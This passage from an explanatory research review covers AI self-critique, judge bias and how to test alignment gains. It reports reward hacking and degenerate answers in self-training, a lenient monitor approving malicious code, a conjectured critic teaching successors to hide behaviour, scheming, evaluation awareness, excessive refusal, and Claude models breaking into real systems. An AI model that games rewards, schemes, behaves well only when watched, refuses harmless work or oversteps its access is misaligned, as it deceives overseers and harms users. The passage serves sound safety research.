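In a test on its own code, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a broken one about 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but only 92 percent of the time when the patch came from its previous turn. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code in the same format and stayed at 99 percent, so the format alone didn't cause the drop. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

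Khullar and colleagues found that in one setting this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Moving the review into a new conversation usually avoids it, which is consistent with Pan's results for an offline judge. Khullar and colleagues tested short, fairly simple scenarios, so we don't know how large the effect is in long working sessions.

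A new conversation therefore removes one source of error, but the answer may still contain a mistake that the judge finds convincing.

### Answer first, then judge

Zhou derives a limit on how far the judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. If A is the author's true accuracy, then

pass rate − A = (1 − A) × share of wrong answers accepted − A × share of right answers rejected

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy, A, can't be more than 1 − A, because no pass rate exceeds 100 percent. With accuracy near 0.20, the limit was 0.79 and the measured gap was 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was 0.09. A small gap is less reassuring for rare, serious harms, because the judge could approve every harmful answer from a model that is safe 99 percent of the time and the gap would still be only one percentage point.

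Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring did not fix the inflation, and the judge still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and to accept the candidate answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

A judge that answers independently of the author accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7 percent. When Zhou had the judge solve each math problem without seeing the candidate answer and used the result as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This prevented the reward hacking but didn't improve the model's accuracy.

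The conditions were favourable because the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, while the restricted author got about 20 percent right. A self-critique loop rarely has such a gap between critic and author. On programming problems, answering the problem before judging helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but made the 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because the smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

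The method also needs answers that a program can match, and Zhou leaves extensions to open-ended text for later work. For example, a judge of product descriptions could list the facts a buyer needs before reading the draft, and then check the draft against the list. But if the judge misclassifies acrylic as wool, its list would contain the same error.

### When self-training collapses

A model can also reward itself by treating its most common answer as correct, without a written verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1.

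On two of three training sets, the self-trained model's best test scores essentially matched those of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy rose at a similar rate, then collapsed between 400 and 600 training steps. The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. The model had started to produce nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

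When a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, the best possible strategy is to give the same answer every time. If 20 of 32 attempts at a problem agree, the average reward is 0.625, whether or not the shared answer is right. If the model answers every problem with 0, the average is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that did this. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

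He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. They trace it to sharpening, which helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct and fails when they don't. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable once the researchers removed incorrect self-generated labels, which is more direct evidence that wrong answers drive the collapse.

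Sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain why one answer spreads to unrelated problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the spread to interactions between problems during training. It also reports that collapse gets worse with larger training sets, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small datasets can prevent it.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Stopping early worked when they held out 1 percent of the problems, with correct answers, to decide when to stop. Taking the labels from the original model instead of the one being trained made training much more stable, with comparable results. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped.

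These experiments are only indirect evidence about critique, because a majority vote contains no criticism and He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. In their preliminary tests, a model that checked its own answers on easily verified tasks kept improving without collapsing. An alignment failure could also be harder to notice than a model that answers 0 to everything. In the two-round example, the answers become more polished as they become more harmful, and early stopping would require someone to recognise the harm.

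### Does model feedback amplify alignment faults?

Some AI safety researchers argue that training on model-written feedback will amplify the original model's flaws. For example, a model that flatters its users may rate flattering answers as more helpful. Training on those ratings then makes the next version flatter more and favor flattery more strongly when it judges answers.

Researchers have observed most of this process, but in separate experiments. Judges share errors with the models they assess, and training a model on its own verdicts has made other judges more likely to accept its wrong answers. Self-training has also turned uncertain wrong answers into confident ones. The experiments that measured correctness exactly were mostly in mathematics and programming. It is plausible that the same process would steadily worsen honesty or harmlessness over many rounds, but this is an extrapolation,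 and the two-round example shows only that this could happen.

The argument also holds only if the judge favours the fault. In Constitutional AI, training on machine judgments made the model more harmless, so amplification is not inevitable. A model that flatters might still recognise flattery when prompted as a critic to look for it. The guarantee from Fu and colleagues covers only the model's confidence, so it doesn't settle the matter.

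The most worrying possibility is that the critic has long-term goals its developers don't want and understands that its scores will train its successor. It could approve answers that serve those goals, or write critiques that teach the successor to hide its behaviour. Developers who had replaced human raters with the model would have fewer chances to notice.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges can pass behavioural traits to a neutral model only through their choices between two answers, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits also pass through a judge's scores. This can happen without the judge intending it. The claim that a critic would do it deliberately, to preserve its own goals, is still conjecture, and none of the experiments described here found such a critic.

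One response is to let the model point out possible faults but leave the final judgment to people. This limits the critic's influence on its successor, but it costs more, and people can also overlook subtle harm. Another is to take the labels from an older or different model. This breaks the feedback loop in which the author and judge change together, but Zhou's results suggest that a different model may still accept many of the same errors.

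Khullar and colleagues also caution that a lenient critic may not be scheming. A monitor that secretly cooperated with the model it was watching would approve that model's bad actions, but they found similar behaviour in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. Developers who see it should first repeat the review in a new conversation, since the critic may have been lenient only because it was reading its own earlier turn.

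## What would count as a robust improvement in alignment

Moving a review into a new conversation can change a model's verdict, and other changes can make a gain from self-critique disappear altogether. A robust improvement is a gain in the true objective that survives a change of judge, prompts, setting and pressure. To put this exactly, let J(f, c) be the average true value of model f's answers under condition c, such as ordinary requests or requests from a pushy seller. Then

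gain(c) = J(trained model, c) − J(original model, c)

An improvement is robust over a list of conditions if the gain is at least m under each one, where m is a margin the developers choose before seeing any results.

Suppose training raises the scarf model's accuracy on ordinary requests from 60 to 95 percent, but the trained model is only 65 percent accurate when the seller mentions how well "pure wool" sold last year. If the original model was 30 percent accurate with such sellers, accuracy rose 35 points in both conditions and the improvement is robust. If the original was already 63 percent accurate with them, training made almost no difference in that condition. Developers therefore have to test both the original and the trained model under every condition.

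Studies also have to report each condition separately, because gains of 35 and 2 points average 18.5, which hides how little the second condition improved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports this problem in a preliminary test of models trained on harmful advice. The overall score across seven dimensions of alignment didn't change, although two of the dimensions had clearly shifted.

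### What each change can reveal

| Change | What a vanished gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| A judge that played no part in training or selection | The model learned the first judge's tastes |
| Kinds of prompt absent from training | It learned a habit tied to familiar requests |
| Long conversations and tool use | It learned to give good single answers, not to act well over many steps |
| People trying to make it misbehave | Its good behaviour gives way when someone pushes |
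| No critique step | The critic did the work and training didn't pass it on |
| Further fine-tuning on another task | The change was shallow enough for unrelated training to undo |
| No sign of a test | The model behaves well when it recognises an evaluation |

A gain can also disappear because the new prompts are so easy that the original model had no room to improve, or because the new judge is too unreliable to detect the difference. Reading some of the failures usually helps identify the cause.

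Testing a model in chat is a poor substitute for testing it with tools. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. More safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, taking actions instead of only answering.

Kaplan's main experiment shows why developers should test a self-critique loop with the critic switched off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and its behaviour changed only at 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, in step with measurements of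 its internal activity. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. A critique step might hide a bad first draft in the same way, although Kaplan studied reasoning, not critique, and used only two small models.

A robust improvement should also survive further fine-tuning, because companies routinely adapt models for jobs such as customer service. Kaplan cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless training data can erode a model's safety training. If the scarf model goes back to saying "pure wool" after being fine-tuned on bookkeeping examples, the self-critique loop had a real but fragile effect.

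A model could behave well under all seven changes by becoming useless. For example, a shop assistant that refuses to describe any product never makes a false claim about wool. Developers therefore also have to check whether the model refuses more harmless requests and whether it has become less capable, for instance at mathematics or following instructions.

### Agents that tune models against safety benchmarks

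*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, reports an experiment that included several of these checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to raise other models' scores on safety benchmarks, then examined how far the gains carried over. The agents designed training for separate, smaller models, so this was not self-critique, but the experiment tests the same inference that a model with a better score is better aligned.

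For each of ten alignment failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program returned scores without showing the copies any test questions.

The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour into the target. A monitor checked their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training data from the agent itself, another frontier model or any model larger than the target. About three-quarters of the proposed methods trained the target partly on its own outputs, which makes them similar to the self-critique loop.

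Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. This makes it hard to score well by succeeding on some benchmarks and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 81, 81 and 1 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 54 percent but a geometric mean of only 19 percent. The researchers also held out one benchmark per failure that the agents were never told about.

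| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed on tuned benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | False premises, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | Unfamiliar disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps for needless advantage | 41% | New games from the same collection |
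| Deception | Saying under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | Stories about two people |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% | Cases under European privacy law |
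| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |

The top-scoring method did better than no training on all ten held-out benchmarks. Some of these tests are harder to pass than others, because going from single prompts to an agent with tools is a much bigger change than going to new games from the same collection.

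The next check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the target for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The researchers had used the held-out benchmarks to decide which method to audit, but they hadn't used the audits to choose the methods, so the audits are better evidence. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and even the longest conversations had only five turns.

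The gains also appeared when the researchers applied the same training method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This shows that the method works on larger models too, but not that any one trained model is robust.

The most informative result came from tuning on one benchmark instead of several, which showed that a higher score on the tuned benchmark may not carry over to others. A team of agents working only on one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9 percent of its gap. The same training closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9 percent on a third. When the experiment was repeated with jailbreaks, three teams each tuned on a different benchmark. All three raised the score on their own benchmark, but their average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

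Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. On deception, the original model scored 7.5 in the audits, where 1 is a perfect score. The method in the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4 and a top method to 5.7, so moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no improvement that the audits could detect. The top method closed about 28 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with the 82 percent that the agents achieved on the tuned benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, since the audit counts only the worst moment of a conversation, but the gain clearly shrank. Much more of the gain remained on prompt injection, where the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and leave open why the returns flatten.

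### What the gains cost

The easiest way for a model to score higher on safety is to refuse more requests. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week tuning GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on ten safety dimensions at once. The submission with the highest safety score reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become less willing to help with harmless requests. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6, less than half the top score. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal.

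The check for lost ability was weaker. In the main experiment, a method failed only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten trained models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance, because it would happen in only about one in a thousand experiments if a fall were as likely as a rise each time.

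Chen and colleagues found that the gains held up under new prompts, in short audits and at a different model size, though the models lost some ability. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### The comparison with human researchers

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea.

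The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw their scores and tried again, about 150 times per failure, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning attempt works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the ability check, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed.

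Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap on deception across runs, against an average of 20 percent for six human proposals. This compares the winners of long searches with untested first ideas. In a fairer comparison, between the best method from each group, the agents' method performed 20 percent better, according to the same summary. The result is good evidence that agents can search through training methods using few resources. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents or humans have better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

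In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap in Petri audits, close to the released model's 72 percent. Because the tuning targeted these audits, the 65 percent is comparable to the tuned scores in the main experiment, not to its independent checks.

### Anti-scheming training

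In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for hidden misbehaviour, published a study of scheming, a more worrying failure in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers measured scheming through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

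Researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The principles resemble a constitution, but the model applies them while planning its action and doesn't use them to criticise a finished draft.

The tests were a serious attempt to check generalisation. They consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built using methods different from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for each model.

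On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the drop was smaller. One possible reason is that the trained models had become better at detecting tests.

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to check whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in an evaluation, and rarer when they inserted them. The models also recognised tests more often after the anti-scheming training, which may explain part of the thirtyfold drop in covert actions.

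A simple formula shows how much this could explain:

covert rate = aware share × rate when aware + unaware share × rate when unaware

A model might recognise 20 percent of tests, and act covertly in 5 percent of the tests it recognises and 15 percent of the others, for an overall rate of 13 percent. If training only makes it recognise 80 percent of tests, the overall rate falls to 7 percent, which looks like a big improvement even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. Recognising more tests couldn't bring this model's rate below 5 percent, so a fall to 0.4 percent would have to include a real change in behaviour. But if the model never acted covertly in tests it recognised, recognising more of them could produce a reduction of any size. Explaining a reduction therefore requires knowing the rate within each group as well as the overall rate.

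### Knowing whether a model suspects a test

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that models don't reliably mention being tested, so sorting tests by whether the model mentions it doesn't solve the problem. They looked in six open models for a direction in each one's internal activity that separates "you are talking to a real user" from "you are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer of every model, this direction could also distinguish a benchmark question from a real user's message more than 70 percent of the time when given one of each, compared with 50 percent by chance.

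At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Prompts that the models internally represented as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. So if a model doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that it takes the situation for real. But even if a model represents benchmark questions and real messages differently, that doesn't show it acts on the difference.

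The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from a British government institute, separately measures whether models mention a test without prompting and whether they can tell tests from real use when asked. It also points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable. If developers don't yet let models do a high-stakes job, a model given that job has good reason to think the situation is staged.

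A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave very differently. Kaplan cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But evaluators take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

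A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured security exercises. Some of the models had treated the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be observed needs testing in situations it believes are unobserved, while one that behaves badly when it thinks nothing is real needs testing in situations it believes are simulated. Developers should therefore record what a model appears to believe about its situation and not assume that it behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

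### Can any finite set of tests show a disposition?

No matter how many tests a model passes, it could still fail the next one. Santos-Grueiro proves a precise version of this for models that can recognise evaluations. In practice, Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the security incidents, and the company says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

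A claim of limited strength doesn't require certainty. If a model makes no false claims in 500 varied requests, its true rate of false claims on requests of that sort is probably below 0.6 percent. This follows from the standard rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A shop can act on that result, even though it doesn't establish that the model is honest in general.

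Passing several different kinds of tests can also support a broader claim than passing any one of them. Suppose a model with a general tendency to honesty would pass each test with probability 0.9, and a model with only a narrow habit would pass with probability 0.3. One pass then favours the general tendency by 3 to 1, and four passes favour it by 81 to 1 if the tests are independent.

The sceptic still has a point about that condition. If all four tests are recognisable as tests, they may share one weakness and together provide little more evidence than one. If the rival explanation is that the model recognises every evaluation and behaves well in it, both explanations predict a pass each time, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many tests the model passes. The reply therefore works for ordinary overfitting to a benchmark, but evidence against a model that hides its behaviour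 has to come from other sources, such as readings of internal activity or monitoring of real use.

### A test of a four-round loop

Suppose developers want to know whether four rounds of self-critique, followed by training on the final revisions, make a shop assistant more honest. They compare six versions of the same model, with the critic's principles in the first prompt of each:

- the original, with no further training
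- one trained on its unselected first drafts
- one trained on the best of eight independent drafts, as chosen by the model itself
- one trained on revisions after a single round
- one trained on revisions after four rounds
- one trained on revisions after four rounds of critiques written for other drafts

Four rounds of self-critique take nine calls to the model: one draft, four critiques and four revisions. Writing eight drafts and choosing one also takes nine calls, so neither method benefits from extra calls. The developers train each version five times, because a single run might do well by chance. All versions answer the test prompts directly, without a critic.

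The main judge is a model from another company that had no role in training or selection. It lists the facts in the seller's request before it reads the answer. The model that served as critic also scores the answers, but only so that the developers can see whether its scores differ from the others. People then read 700 answers that the main judge passed from the original model and 700 from the four-round model, without knowing which model wrote each one. If they find 14 false claims in the original model's answers and 42 in the four-round model's, the judge is missing more of the trained model's errors, and an apparent gain of 5 percentage points shrinks to about 1.

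**Prompts.** There are seven sets:

1. new requests of the familiar kind
2. unfamiliar tasks, such as letters to insurers
3. conversations of 20 turns
4. jobs with tools, such as updating a live product page
5. requests from sellers who push for a false claim
6. familiar requests again, after both models have had the same further training in bookkeeping
7. requests from real shop traffic, with nothing to suggest a test

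The developers also have a separate copy of each model label each prompt as a test or real use. If training has made the model more likely to label prompts as tests, they compare the two models again on only the prompts that both copies labeled as real use.

**Sample size.** Before comparing anything, the developers sample the original model twice on the same prompts, as Kaplan recommends. The two samples should show no difference beyond noise. For the real comparison, suppose the original makes a false claim on 10 percent of prompts and the trained model on 5 percent, with 7 percent of prompts improving and 2 percent getting worse. The developers require a gain of at least 2 points. The number of prompts needed is then

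n = (1.96 + z)² × (d − g²) / (g − m)²

where d is the share of prompts on which the models differ (0.09), g is the gain (0.05), m is the margin (0.02), and z depends on how reliably the test should detect the gain. For an 80 percent chance, z is 0.84 and n is about 760.

But the improvement has to pass in all seven sets. If a truly robust improvement has an 80 percent chance of passing in each set, and the sets are independent, it passes in all seven only 21 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, it needs a 97 percent chance in each set, so z becomes 1.86 and n becomes about 1,420 prompts per set. The total is nearly 10,000 prompts, and each has to present a different situation. Kaplan treats six paraphrases of a question as a single unit, since a model is likely to answer them alike.

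Another 1,000 prompts are harmless requests that might sound alarming, such as how to kill moths in a wardrobe, and 1,000 more test mathematics and instruction-following. The developers have to show that refusals of the harmless requests rose by less than 2 points and that performance on the mathematics and instruction-following prompts fell by less than 3. The burden of proof was the opposite in the agents' experiment, where a loss counted only if the data established it.

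With 1,420 prompts, the 95 percent interval around a gain extends about 1.5 points each way. A gain of 5 points passes because its interval starts at about 3.5, above the margin of 2. A gain of 0.3 fails because its interval ends at about 1.8. A gain of 2.5 is undecided because its interval includes the margin, so the developers need more prompts before they claim anything.

The loop's improvement is robust across these conditions if the four-round model passes in all seven sets and stays within both cost limits. To attribute the improvement to the critique, developers also need to show that the four-round model beats the versions trained on the best of eight drafts and on mismatched critiques. They can test this on all the prompts together. If the four-round model only ties with the best-of-eight version, the improvement is still real, but choosing among drafts would have worked as well.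 If it ties with the single-round version, the other three rounds added no improvement.

Two results would count heavily against the loop. In the first, the critic's score rises but the human readers find as many false claims as before, which is reward hacking. In the second, the gain appears in the six staged sets but not in real shop traffic, and the model has become better at telling the two apart, which would mean the developers had trained it to recognise their tests.
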